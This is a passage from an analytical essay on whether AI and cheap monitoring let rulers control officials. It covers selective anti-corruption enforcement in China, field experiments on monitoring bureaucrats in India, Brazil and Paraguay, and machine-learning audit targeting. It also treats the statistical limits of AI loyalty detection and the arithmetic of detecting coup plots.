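For this to leave the ruler with no more true charges than at 5% detection, the number of bribe-taking opponents would have to fall from 20 to about one. That is a steep fall, but opponents have the most reason to stop because they are the most likely to be punished. Loyal officials have much less reason, because deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the ruler acts on it. If the ruler always protects them, even perfect detection deters none of them. Deterrence also does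 not erase past offences. Zhu and Zhang cite research that found an average gap of five to eight years between an official's first corrupt act and its discovery in China.

Publishing the results would limit the ruler more directly. If auditors released all 400 findings at once, the ruler would have to punish the 384 other officials or openly let them off. The officials would also be much harder to blackmail, since their crimes would already be public. But the ruler could still threaten to prosecute them if the prosecutor takes orders from the ruler.

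Wang and Dickson (2021) compared surveys from before and during China's anti-corruption campaign and argue that corruption investigations can undermine support for the regime, because the scandals change what citizens believe about officials in general. A government may therefore keep findings quiet to protect its reputation, so secrecy alone does not prove that it wants to use them for blackmail.

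### Signs that tell the two apart

| Question | Honest enforcement | Political enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt? | Nobody, including the ruler's relatives and close allies | The ruler's circle |
| Who opens and closes files? | Investigators, under rules that apply to everyone | The ruler, or people who depend on the ruler |
| Do allies face charges at the same rate? | Yes, when the evidence is similar | No, their files stay closed |
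| When do charges come? | Soon after discovery | After a quarrel, before an election or when a rival leaves office |
| What happens to the other files? | Investigators close them with reasons | Someone keeps them for later |

Comparisons of prosecution rates have to account for the evidence against each group, because an impartial prosecutor will charge fewer of the ruler's allies if they are more honest. Uneven enforcement may also reflect a shortage of investigators, although a scholar interviewed in the Current Digest of the Chinese Press (2026) warned against always assuming this, since it can be a deliberate strategy.

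A long list of convictions is weak evidence of fairness. In the example, the ruler could punish all 16 opponents on file and add 84 other officials. Opponents would be only 16% of those punished, so the campaign would look broad. But the ruler would have punished every opponent on file and only 22% of the other officials on file. An outsider could not work this out without knowing about the 300 files that did not lead to punishment.

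### Whom has China's campaign targeted?

China is the main test case because the anti-corruption campaign that Xi Jinping began in late 2012 has reached so many officials. Discipline inspectors do not publish the cases they choose not to pursue. Lorentzen and Lu (2018), in *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign*, partly got around this by studying everyone who held certain posts, whether or not they later faced charges.

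Of the 322 people who sat on provincial party standing committees in 2012, 41 shared a home province, a university or a past workplace with Xi. By late 2015, investigators had brought cases against none of those 41 and 27 of the other 281. At the same rate, about four of the 41 would have faced cases. The difference would arise by chance about three times in 100. Similar links to the other six members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, gave no clear protection.

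This suggests that Xi's associates were exempt, but the finding depends on about four missing cases, and attending the same university doesn't show that two people are friends. Xi might instead have surrounded himself with unusually honest people, though Lorentzen and Lu think this explanation conflicts with press reports about his family's wealth.

They also found good evidence that the campaign went after real corruption. Cities where private firms complained more about courts, permits and corruption in a 2012 World Bank survey later tended to lose more officials to the campaign. The survey covered 2,700 firms in 23 cities. Among 486 city leaders, the average risk of investigation was 11%. Leaders promoted despite slow economic growth and without the usual experience in a provincial head office were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to face investigation than their promotion and record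 would separately predict. Lorentzen and Lu suspect that many of these leaders had bought their promotions or joined in their superiors' corruption.

The campaign's main targets do not appear to have been Xi's rivals either. Lorentzen and Lu mapped the reported ties among more than 1,000 fallen officials and ranked them by the size and importance of their networks. Zhou Yongkang, Ling Jihua and Su Rong, all powerful patrons, ranked highest. None was widely seen as a direct competitor for the leadership. Bo Xilai, who was, ranked 49th, which means relatively few of his associates had fallen. Lorentzen and Lu also cite Ting Chen and James Kung's finding that the campaign sharply reduced the steep discounts politically connected firms had been getting on public land.

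Some of the evidence is partly circular. Lorentzen and Lu found that in the three patrons' home territories, city leaders with more corrupt colleagues were more likely to be promoted, but they measured corruption by counting later indictments. A purge of the patrons' followers could produce the same pattern. The business survey avoids this problem because it came before the campaign. Together, the results support their conclusion that the campaign served both purposes. It seems that most of its targets were corrupt and that it spared people close to Xi.

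Zhu and Zhang found political targeting in an earlier period. They counted the officials of county rank or above whom prosecutors investigated in each of China's 31 provinces every year from 1996 to 2012, and recorded whether each provincial party chief and the previous one had patrons in the same top-level faction. When a chief from one strong faction replaced a chief from another, investigations rose by 13 to 17 a year, or 15% to 20% of the average. They did not rise when both chiefs came from the same faction. The increase became clear only in the third year, perhaps because a new chief first had to gain control of the local inspectors. Investigations did not rise significantly under chiefs who had already worked in the province for a long time, which fits the idea that newcomers were breaking up a rival's network. The data end as Xi took office, so they show that party leaders used investigations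 this way before him, but not what he did.

### The military purges

Neither study covers the armed forces, where the recent purges have been heaviest. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022 and another 65 who are missing or may have fallen. The Cipher Brief compares that total of 101 with 176 officers of those ranks. A CSIS database (2026) lists 47 people who were full generals in 2022 or reached that rank later. By 20 February 2026, 41 of them had fallen or possibly fallen.

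The counts rely partly on who missed important meetings, and they do not show whether ties to Xi mattered. This would be hard to test because 87% of the top generals are gone, leaving few others to compare them with. The figures do rule out a blanket exemption for officers promoted under Xi. Investigators may have followed the evidence regardless of whom it implicated, or Xi may have come to distrust people he had promoted himself.

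Official statements do not settle whether China's military purges target corruption or disloyalty. IDSA's *Xi Jinping, the Chinese Military and the Struggle for Power* quotes the defence ministry's January 2026 announcement that Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, were under investigation for suspected "serious violations of discipline and law". That phrase could mean disloyalty as well as bribery. The experts in CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* discuss fighting corruption, securing loyalty and modernising the military as aims, and the report calls outside understanding "at best partial". An analysis in China Leadership Monitor argues that the purges show both Xi's ability to remove powerful subordinates and his failure to make the military bureaucracy follow earlier orders.

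Chinese officials face the same uncertainty with much more at stake. *Decline of Factions* argues that officials below the top cannot reliably tell whether the campaign is about factions, public support or corruption itself, and that this greatly affects their political decisions.

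## Does monitoring change how officials behave?

Monitoring matters only if it changes how officials behave or if someone acts on the findings. Researchers have tested this in the field for about two decades, mostly with tools much simpler than AI, such as time clocks, phone calls, location tracking and teams of auditors. They have generally found that monitoring improves work that is easy to count, such as days on duty or cheques delivered, when someone with power wants to act on the results, but achieves little when superiors ignore them. It can also damage work that depends on judgement. These conditions depend little on the tool, so they probably apply to AI as well.

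### Replacing officials' own reports

China's central government used to depend on city officials for its air pollution figures. Automatic monitoring began in 2014 (American Economic Association, *Automating air pollution monitoring*, 2022). *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the readings just before and just after the switch, which came on different days in different cities. The air doesn't get dirtier on the day a new machine starts, so a sudden jump in the figures measures earlier false reporting.

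Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) rose by 35% at once and stayed there, so the old figures had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had kept people from protecting themselves.

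This is about as clear a success as the field offers, but it was an easy case. The central government wanted the true number, a machine could measure it, and its accuracy no longer depended on officials' honesty. Few parts of an official's job meet those conditions. Where people still report the figures, punishment can help. *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, by Nian, studies a 2009 Chinese reform that punished officials for falsifying economic data. The reform reduced the exaggeration of growth by an amount equal to 5% of reported growth, mainly because officials feared for their reputations.

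### Officials who expect a check

In May 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began handing out about $0.9 billion in cheques to 5.7 million farmers, relying mainly on 498 local agricultural officers to distribute them. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, picked about a quarter of these officers at random. The state's commissioner of agriculture told them by video that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers, ask whether and when the cheque had arrived, and report the results to the officers and their superiors. The researchers then checked bank records to see which farmers had cashed their cheques.

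Where officers had not been told they would be checked, 83% of farmers eventually got their money. Announcing the checks raised this by 1.3 percentage points, which left 7.8% fewer farmers unpaid. The effect was small, but achieving it cost only 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered. Officers must have responded to the expectation of being checked, because nearly all the cheques had gone out before any officer saw a report. The results carried no formal bonus or penalty.

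Muralidharan and colleagues also found that the farmers' answers matched the bank records 88.6% of the time. They thought the answers were reliable enough for deciding which officers needed prompting, but perhaps not for more serious action without several rounds of data. Most governments that rely on such calls will have no bank records to check the answers against.

Paraguay's government gave location-tracking phones to agricultural advisers, who spend most of their time driving out to farms. Supervisors could see where the advisers were and how long they stayed. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, assigned the phones at random and called farmers to ask about visits. The phones raised the share of farmers who had seen their adviser in the past week by 6 percentage points, or 22%. The advisers did not make their visits shorter,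 and their pay did not depend on the results.

Before assigning the phones, the researchers asked supervisors in the larger offices which half of their advisers should get one. The whole gain came from the advisers the supervisors picked. Phones raised their weekly visits by 15.4 points, while visits by the others fell by 3.6 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Dal Bó and colleagues' model allows for people who resent being watched and work less as a result. The supervisors seem to have known who would respond, and the advisers' age, sex, personality scores and memory tests did little to explain the supervisors' choices.

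A central government may be able to do without that local knowledge. The researchers estimate that a ministry could raise visits by 9 points if it first ran an experiment to learn which kinds of adviser respond, then gave phones to those kinds. Letting supervisors choose would raise visits by 7.7 points, and handing out the same number of phones at random would raise them by 4.8. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the comparison between picked and unpicked advisers rests on only 94 people. Still, AI software that predicts how each official will react to monitoring would make a ruler less dependent on middle managers.

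### The Brazilian audits

In 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller's office began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery to combat theft by local governments. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two to examine the accounts, inspect building works and check whether services had reached residents, then published the reports online. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares municipalities facing a repeat audit with those facing their first. Because a lottery chose both groups, the earlier audit is the likely cause of any difference between them.

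Corruption was 8% lower in municipalities that had been audited before. Each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality also reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with local media, where a mayor was likely to hear about it. Avis and colleagues estimate that 72% of the effect came from fear of legal consequences. That fear had some basis, since a past audit made later legal action 20% more likely. The study found less support for an effect through elections.

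The auditors found that 30% of the money they examined had been diverted. An 8% reduction, if it applied evenly to money, would only lower that share to about 28%. Stronger threats of an audit seem to reduce corruption more, which fits the deterrence formula. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment in which the comptroller warned 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. They also cite Olken's experiment in Indonesia, where 24% of the funds for village infrastructure went missing. The certainty of an audit reduced that share by 8 percentage points.

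The Brazilian audits did much less to change the staff under the mayors. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found only one short-run improvement in the bureaucracy. Managerial practices improved for four years, but only in highly corrupt municipalities. They call this surprising because the same audits removed corrupt politicians and the law allows severe penalties for corrupt bureaucrats. Avis and colleagues likewise found no sign that audits reduced mismanagement, as distinct from corruption. Deterring a mayor from stealing does not teach municipal staff how to run a tender properly.

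### When superiors ignore the results

In the Udaipur district of the Indian state of Rajasthan, government nurses were often absent from village health centres. A local charity, Seva Mandir, agreed with the government to install tamper-proof time-stamping machines, which nurses had to use three times a day. The district's chief health officer announced that nurses who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay, and that the government would suspend those who did so again.

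Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, used unannounced visits to measure nurses' attendance at health centres. Among centres with a single nurse, 33 were randomly chosen to be monitored on Mondays, and 39 others served as a comparison group. In the first six months, nurses were present on 59% of Mondays at the monitored centres and 30% at the others. Over the next eight months, the figure was 43% for both groups.

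The machines still worked, but the local health administration let nurses claim more and more "exempt days" for meetings, surveys and other official work, even though it was supposed to check these claims. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the administration deliberately undermined the scheme and that getting nurses to come to work was a low priority for it. The Hunan counties that turned off Zero Trust undermined monitoring more openly. Excused absences are harder for a distant government to notice than a system that has been turned off, because the machines still run and the reports still arrive.

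In 2010 the state of Karnataka, in southern India, began recording the thumbprints of doctors, nurses and other health centre staff at the start and end of each working day and sending them to a central office by mobile phone. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017), in *The devil is in the details*, randomly chose 140 of 322 health centres to use the system. Staff presence rose by 14.7%. The gain came from nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians. There was no detectable change among doctors, who had been present only 36% of the time beforehand.

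The state never used the data to deduct leave from absent staff, although this was the purpose of the programme. Civil service rules made deductions cumbersome, and local supervisors approved most of the doctors' requests for exemptions. The supervisors told the researchers they expected doctors to turn up on about half of the required days. Officials also feared that doctors would leave for private practice, where they could earn more. That fear was reasonable, since many rural posts were already vacant and the state might not have been able to replace doctors who left.

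The programme had drawbacks even without penalties. Doctors and nurses at the monitored centres were less satisfied with their jobs, and fewer nurses, pharmacists and technicians applied to transfer there. Families paid more for deliveries, and women were less likely to know about the benefits the state owed them. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff made up for the loss of free time by taking more from patients. But the share of babies born weighing less than 2.5 kilograms fell by 4.6 percentage points, a large benefit if it was not due to chance. According to J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*, the state ended the programme because it had not improved doctors' attendance.

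These failures are only partly reassuring about political monitoring. They show that local managers can defeat a system that their superiors do not care much about. A ruler who fears a coup will care far more about disloyal officers than Karnataka's government cared about absent doctors, and the Turkish navy did act on its scores.

### Work that needs judgement

Much government work is harder to measure than whether a nurse is at the health centre. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, by Rasul and Daniel Rogger, covers 4,700 projects of the Nigerian civil service. It combines independent engineering assessments of each project's progress with a survey of management in the organisations responsible. Organisations that gave their staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer.

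This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since ministers may impose more monitoring on departments that are already failing. *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity*, a later study of over 3,600 tasks in 45 Ghanaian government organisations, found that the negative link between monitoring and finished work was weaker for tasks that were clearly defined from the start. One possible explanation is that supervisors can check a well-defined task without distorting it, while staff with vaguer tasks spend their effort on whatever the supervisor can see.

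The best causal evidence comes from Punjab, Pakistan, where officers who buy goods for public offices need a monitor's approval. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 of these officers in 26 districts. The experiment shifted authority from monitors to some officers and offered some officers performance pay. The shift in authority lowered the prices officers paid by 9% without lowering quality. Prices should have risen if the officers had mainly wanted to steal.

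The effect depended on who had been monitoring the officers. Prices fell more where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bandiera and colleagues report that performance pay helped only where the monitor did not cause such delays. This is presumably because officers cannot earn a bonus for good prices while they wait for someone else's approval.

The experiment is an argument against the kind of monitoring that requires permission in advance. VoxDev's *Autonomy* recommends giving officers more freedom to buy and rigorously auditing their purchases afterwards. Software that scans purchases after payment could fit that advice well. But if an alert freezes a payment until someone clears it, officers must again wait for approval. If the software issued as many alerts as Hubei's tender system does, they could have to wait for approval on almost every purchase.

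### Fear of the inspector

Officials can also respond to monitoring by doing less. Wang's *Frightened Mandarins* studied this in China, where provincial inspection teams made 2,905 visits to lower-level governments between 2013 and 2017. The teams gave only a few days' notice, and half of the visits lasted longer than 39 days. Wang matched the visits with records of more than 545,000 plots of land that local officials had put up for auction. Selling land is central to the work of Chinese local governments, and officials have to propose each sale.

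When an inspection team was in a county, the area of land that officials proposed for auction fell by about 15% in the following month. A second method, which compared each county with others that had the same history of inspections, put the drop at 25% to 40%. The decline lasted several months. Wang found similar signs in tax collection and environmental regulation.

Wang used data on arrests and suspicious land prices to test whether land sales fell because there were fewer corrupt deals, and concluded that this was unlikely. Auctions were also the method of sale that China had introduced to prevent corruption. Some of the abandoned projects may not have been worth building, so the study is better evidence that officials became cautious than that the public lost out.

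The interviews help explain why honest officials were afraid too. To get anything done, they often broke minor rules. They borrowed money from one project's budget to finish another, or filled in forms carelessly because there were too many. They did not profit from this, but inspectors enforced party discipline and paperwork rules as well as the criminal law, and the inspectors' promotion depended on how many cases they found. A common idiom among officials, "do no work, make no mistakes", describes the safest response.

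The party responded to this inaction with more monitoring. County governments ran campaigns against it, and the city of Luoyang set up secret units to report officials who were avoiding work. AI could make officials more fearful. Inspectors who visit for six weeks see only a small sample of an official's shortcuts, while software that reads every document could find nearly all of them, including old ones. Under selective enforcement, any of these could later serve as a pretext for punishment.

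Anti-corruption campaigns may also affect who wants to work for the state. SCCEI's *The Impact of Anticorruption Enforcement on China's Entry-Level Civil Servants* summarises a study of new recruits. For each additional senior official investigated in a province that year, recruits from the province reported 22% fewer college activities and 19% to 25% fewer significant achievements. Fewer of them came from poorer families. The suggested reason is that the crackdown cut off informal income, so strong candidates and those who needed the money looked for better-paid jobs elsewhere. If so, a government that curbs bribery may have to raise salaries to keep attracting able people.

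### Can a model choose better than a lottery?

Audits are expensive, so a government would like to send auditors where they will find the most corruption. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni (2025) trained a model on Brazilian municipal budgets to predict what the comptroller's auditors would find. In their simulations, choosing audits with the model would catch almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as choosing the same number by lottery.

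Guido de Blasio, Alessio D'Ignazio and Marco Letta (2022) did something similar for Italy in *Gotham City*. Using data from 2011, their model correctly identified over 70% of the municipalities where police would record corruption offences over the next three years. That figure does not account for false alarms in other municipalities. The gains in both studies are simulated, since no auditor acted on the scores. Both models also rate places, and identifying the guilty individuals in a town hall is harder.

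The Brazilian model was trained on audits of municipalities chosen by lottery, so its data came from a fair sample of places. The Italian model was trained on police records, so it may partly predict where the police look. A government that replaced its lottery entirely with a model would create the same problem, because each new round of data would cover only the places the model had already flagged.

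Targeting also changes deterrence. Suppose a government can audit 10 of 100 municipalities each year, and a model divides them into high-risk and low-risk halves. An audit always detects any bribe the mayor took, and a mayor who is caught loses 200,000. The table shows the smallest bribe worth taking if mayors know which half their municipality is in.

| How the government uses its ten audits | High-risk half | Low-risk half |
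|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all 100 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| All ten in the high-risk half | 40,000 | Any bribe |
| Eight in the high-risk half, two in the other | 32,000 | 8,000 |

Sending every auditor to the high-risk half catches more people at first, but mayors in the other half learn that they won't be audited. Keeping two audits for the low-risk half preserves some deterrence there and provides new data for correcting the model. A public lottery also prevents the government from sending auditors only to towns run by the opposition, whereas a government that controls the model can choose inputs that single those towns out.

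## Can a machine tell who is loyal?

At the end of June 2022, a research institute in the Chinese city of Hefei posted a video for the Communist Party's anniversary on 1 July, advertising software that gauged how party members reacted to political lessons. According to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty*, the institute wrote that the equipment combined facial expressions, brain waves and skin conductivity to measure people's "concentration, recognition and mastery" of the material. The video showed a researcher taking a test at a screen and getting a score and an analysis. Some commenters called it "high-tech brainwashing", and the post soon disappeared.

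Foreign media reported this as a loyalty test. The institute's text was mostly about attention and learning, but it also used a party slogan about gratitude and obedience. Radio Free Asia took the slogan to describe what the device measured, while Huang (2022), in *China Boasts of 'Mind-reading' Artificial Intelligence that Supports 'AI-tocracy'*, took it to describe feelings the institute hoped to strengthen.

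The evidence is thin on either reading. Sankaran (2022) pointed out in *Scientists in China claim they developed AI to measure people's loyalty* that the claim had no peer-reviewed study behind it. The test subjects were 43 party members on the institute's own research team, according to Asia Financial's *China Taps AI to Gauge 'Loyalty' of Party Members*. To check a loyalty score, the researchers would have needed some people they knew to be disloyal, and their own colleagues are unlikely to have included any. Huang also mentions a party school in Sichuan that had a system for "calculating" members' loyalty as early as 2017, but gives no test results for it.

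### Faces, pulses and lies

Software can detect whether someone is looking at a screen, but detecting what they feel is much harder. Psychologists still disagree about how much faces reveal emotion. A review by Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, argues that people express emotions with their whole bodies and in ways that depend on the situation. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors portraying 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise were linked to particular facial movements with even moderate reliability. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere read the same emotions in the same faces.

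Even a machine that read emotions perfectly would not measure loyalty. A loyal official may be bored after sitting through the same lesson six times, and a plotter has good reason to look attentive.

The polygraph is a better guide to how a loyalty machine might perform, because governments have long used it on their own staff. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) summarises a review of the evidence by American scientists. They found that polygraphs can distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance when the questions concern a known event, such as a crime, but are too inaccurate for screening employees in general. The full review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), explains that screening questions have to be generic. An employee asked whether they ever revealed classified information may not know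 if a careless remark at dinner counts, and a question about loyalty would be even vaguer.

The US Department of Energy later narrowed its polygraph testing to people it had a specific reason to test. This cut the number of staff subject to polygraphs from an estimated 20,000 or more to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

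The Pentagon polygraphed staff in the summer of 2026, after classified details about weapons stockpiles appeared in the press. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reports that several dozen people took the tests, including some of the highest-ranking officers. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports about 50 on the Joint Staff. Two of CBS News' sources said that nobody failed the questions about leaking. If they are right, the leaker either was not tested or passed, and the tests cannot show which.

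### Words, acts and a crisis that has not happened

The Pentagon was at least looking for something somebody had done, whereas a ruler who wants to know whether officials are loyal may be asking about their stated views, their behaviour, or what they would do in a crisis.

Officials state their views in emails, chat messages and speeches, which a language model can easily sort. Leaking a file or delaying an order leaves traces in access logs and in the dates on documents. But there is no record of how a colonel would respond to an order to fire on a crowd, because nobody has given the order. Even the colonel may not know, and may intend to obey but change their mind when the neighbouring brigade refuses.

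Software can only guess at the colonel's choice from views and behaviour, which are poor evidence. Someone who complains about a policy in every meeting may still defend the government that made it. A developer also can't easily train a model to make the guess, because most countries have had few coups to learn from.

### Why does the same tool work for bribery and fail for loyalty?

Suppose, generously, that software could detect 90% of the disloyal officials in a state and wrongly flag only 1% of the loyal ones. Its usefulness would still depend heavily on the base rate, the share of officials who really are disloyal. If r is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the rate of false positives (innocent people whom the system flags), then

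share of flags that are right = (r × d) / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

The table applies this to two million officials, with the same error rates for disloyalty and corruption.

| Trait | Officials who have it | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyalty, 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 19,980 | 8% |
| Corruption, 1 in 10 | 200,000 | 180,000 | 18,000 | 91% |

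Nearly all of the difference comes from how common the trait is. With these error rates, most flags are wrong unless more than about 1.1% of officials have the trait.

A list with an 8% success rate is still useful to a ruler, because it is about 80 times better than picking officials at random, which would find one disloyal person in a thousand. The list also contains 90% of the disloyal officials. Giving everyone on it a second test with the same error rates would leave 1,620 disloyal officials and about 200 loyal ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first.

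An investigator can check a suspicion of bribery against bank records or a deed, but the check on a suspicion of disloyalty is often another reading of the same messages, which will probably repeat the first reading's mistakes. These mistakes also stay hidden, because officials dismissed for disloyalty can never show that they would have stayed loyal. A government could therefore use a monitoring system for ten years without learning its error rate.

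### The calibration dilemma

A ruler can reduce false positives by raising the threshold for an alert, but then more disloyal officials go undetected. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". In the example above, if a lower threshold raises detection to 99% and the false positive rate to 5%, the system misses only 20 disloyal officials but wrongly flags 99,900 loyal ones. If a higher threshold cuts detection to 50% and the false positive rate to 0.1%, the system wrongly flags only 1,998 loyal officials but misses 1,000 disloyal ones.

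Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that regimes swing back and forth between being strict and being lax, because wrongful accusations anger people and missed opponents are dangerous. They call this "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's Covid controls, which local officials enforced rigidly for almost three years. Protests spread across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government abruptly relaxed the rules. The example fits loosely, because the health codes were meant for controlling disease and the government was also under economic strain.

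They also write that no amount of processing power can change "this arithmetic of rare events". The formula doesn't change, but a better model can lower both kinds of error. If the system still detected 90% of disloyal officials and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of loyal ones, nine in ten of the officials it flagged would be disloyal. Whether anyone can build such a system depends on how much the records reveal about loyalty, which officials can partly control.

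### Hiding and gaming

People who fear punishment for their opinions often pretend to hold different ones, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. This makes the records less informative. Suppose that in a relaxed ministry 60% of disloyal officials and 5% of loyal ones criticise the leader in writing, so a given disloyal official is 12 times as likely to do so as a given loyal one. The minister then starts dismissing critics, and the shares fall to 2% and 1%, so the disloyal official is only twice as likely to write criticism. Many of those who still complain are loyal people who are blunt or careless, and nearly all the disloyal officials write the same praise as everyone else.

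The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, tested how self-censorship affects AI that censors social media. According to *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023), Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company had built for that purpose. The AI became less accurate as repression increased, because people censored themselves more and left it fewer examples of dissent to learn from.

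The model's accuracy fell most in political crises, "when people reveal their true preferences" (Yang's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*). People then began to write things that were rare in its training data. Training it on more censored posts barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on uncensored Twitter improved it significantly. Law (*China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, 2026) thinks foreign posts can fill only part of the gap, because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that are rare elsewhere.

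Yang's result is about the public's posts, so it applies to officials only by analogy. The ruler's task is, if anything, harder than the censor's, because the ruler has to work out who is lying from speech that is entirely permitted, rather than recognise forbidden speech. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, found that automated censorship in China differs notably from human decisions, and that its main strength is profiling users on a large scale. Profiles might suit a search for disloyal officials better than judging one message at a time, but if officials write cautiously, their profiles will show that caution rather than their loyalty.

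Measures also become less useful once people know they are being judged by them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. If a ministry scores attendance at political lessons, disloyal officials will attend too. Demonstrators in China's 2022 protests held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to detect.

The officials who run a monitoring system can also manipulate it. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to suppress alerts when the leadership wants to hear about stability, and to inflate threats when it wants vigilance. Chinese cities similarly manipulated their air pollution figures until automatic monitors replaced their reports, but there is no equivalent instrument for measuring loyalty.

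### Do these limits apply to officials?

Most of this research concerns ordinary citizens. Officials are fewer, and the state has far better records of them. A ruler can also concentrate on the people who matter most. Suppose the software monitors only 2,000 commanders, of whom 20 are disloyal. With the original error rates, it flags 18 of the disloyal commanders and about 20 loyal ones. Nearly half of the flags are correct, and a security service can easily investigate about 38 people.

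This objection therefore largely answers the base-rate argument, at least for leaks, unexplained meetings and other behaviour that investigators can check. It is much weaker against the problem of hidden preferences, because commanders know they are under surveillance, have a great deal to lose, and may understand the system well enough to evade it.

The shortage of examples that hampered Yang's censorship models may matter less for newer models. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a language model could learn to identify political dissent from only a few examples. Law's claim that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read" is too strong for current models, which were trained on uncensored text from much of the world and can often work out a new allusion from its context.

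A government may still have trouble with its own country's models. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts told Truex in an interview that the Chinese model DeepSeek had refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. A state that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could probably fix much of this with further training. The model would then be better at finding views that officials express, including veiled ones, but no better at detecting views they keep to themselves or predicting choices they have yet to make.

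A ruler may also accept many wrongful dismissals. In the original example, dismissing everyone on the list would remove 19,980 loyal officials, or 1% of the workforce. At $25,000 to recruit and train each successor, replacing them would cost about $500 million. Turkey dismissed several times as many officials after its coup attempt, so some governments are evidently willing to dismiss far more. Anastasopoulos and Lian's prediction of a backlash seems weakest here, since dismissed officials are a small group whom the state can isolate and discredit.

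The objection holds for a single purge but weakens if the ruler purges repeatedly. If the system wrongly flags a new 1% of loyal officials every year, it will have flagged nearly 10% of them within a decade. The purge also leaves in place 200 disloyal officials, the ones who were best at hiding their disloyalty.

Finally, a machine might frighten officials into obedience even if it doesn't work. O'Neill (2026), drawing on a 27-year career at the CIA, calls the tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*. But Schneid (2026) notes in *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* that the tests show how far the department will go to stop leaks, which its staff will also have noticed.

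Fear does need officials to believe that the machine is somewhat accurate. The deterrence formula compared the gain from an offence, b, with the chance of punishment, p, multiplied by the loss, S. If the state also punishes innocent people, with probability q, good behaviour no longer guarantees safety, and an official abstains only when

(p − q) × S > b

If officials think the system picks its victims at random, they expect the same risk of punishment whether or not they are loyal, so the threat does not deter disloyalty. A ruler therefore gains by exaggerating what the machine can do, and loses when its mistakes become widely known. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such exaggeration the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

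Surveillance can change how people behave in public. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) found less unrest after Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI. But PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that Chinese people still protest over land seizures, unpaid wages and local corruption, and that the 2022 demonstrations grew despite heavy censorship. Among officials, fear probably makes leaks and open criticism rarer. It also makes loyal and disloyal officials sound more alike, so a ruler who relies on fear will find it harder to tell them apart.

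## Does cheap monitoring protect a ruler from coups?

Officers planning a coup have to find troops and agree on a time and place, and everyone they approach may report them. Their contacts can also leave traces in phone and travel records, so a ruler who cannot tell who is loyal may still find out who has been meeting whom. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, writes that pervasive AI surveillance makes coups "harder to organize and less likely to occur". That seems right for large plots, but it is much less certain for plots among the few people closest to the ruler.

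### Ten people and a secret

Suppose the security service has the same chance p of detecting each of n plotters, independently of the others, and that detecting one of them exposes the whole plot. The chance that the plot stays secret is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of plotters | Secret if p = 2% | Secret if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 51% |
| 10 | 82% | 11% |
| 30 | 55% | 0.1% |

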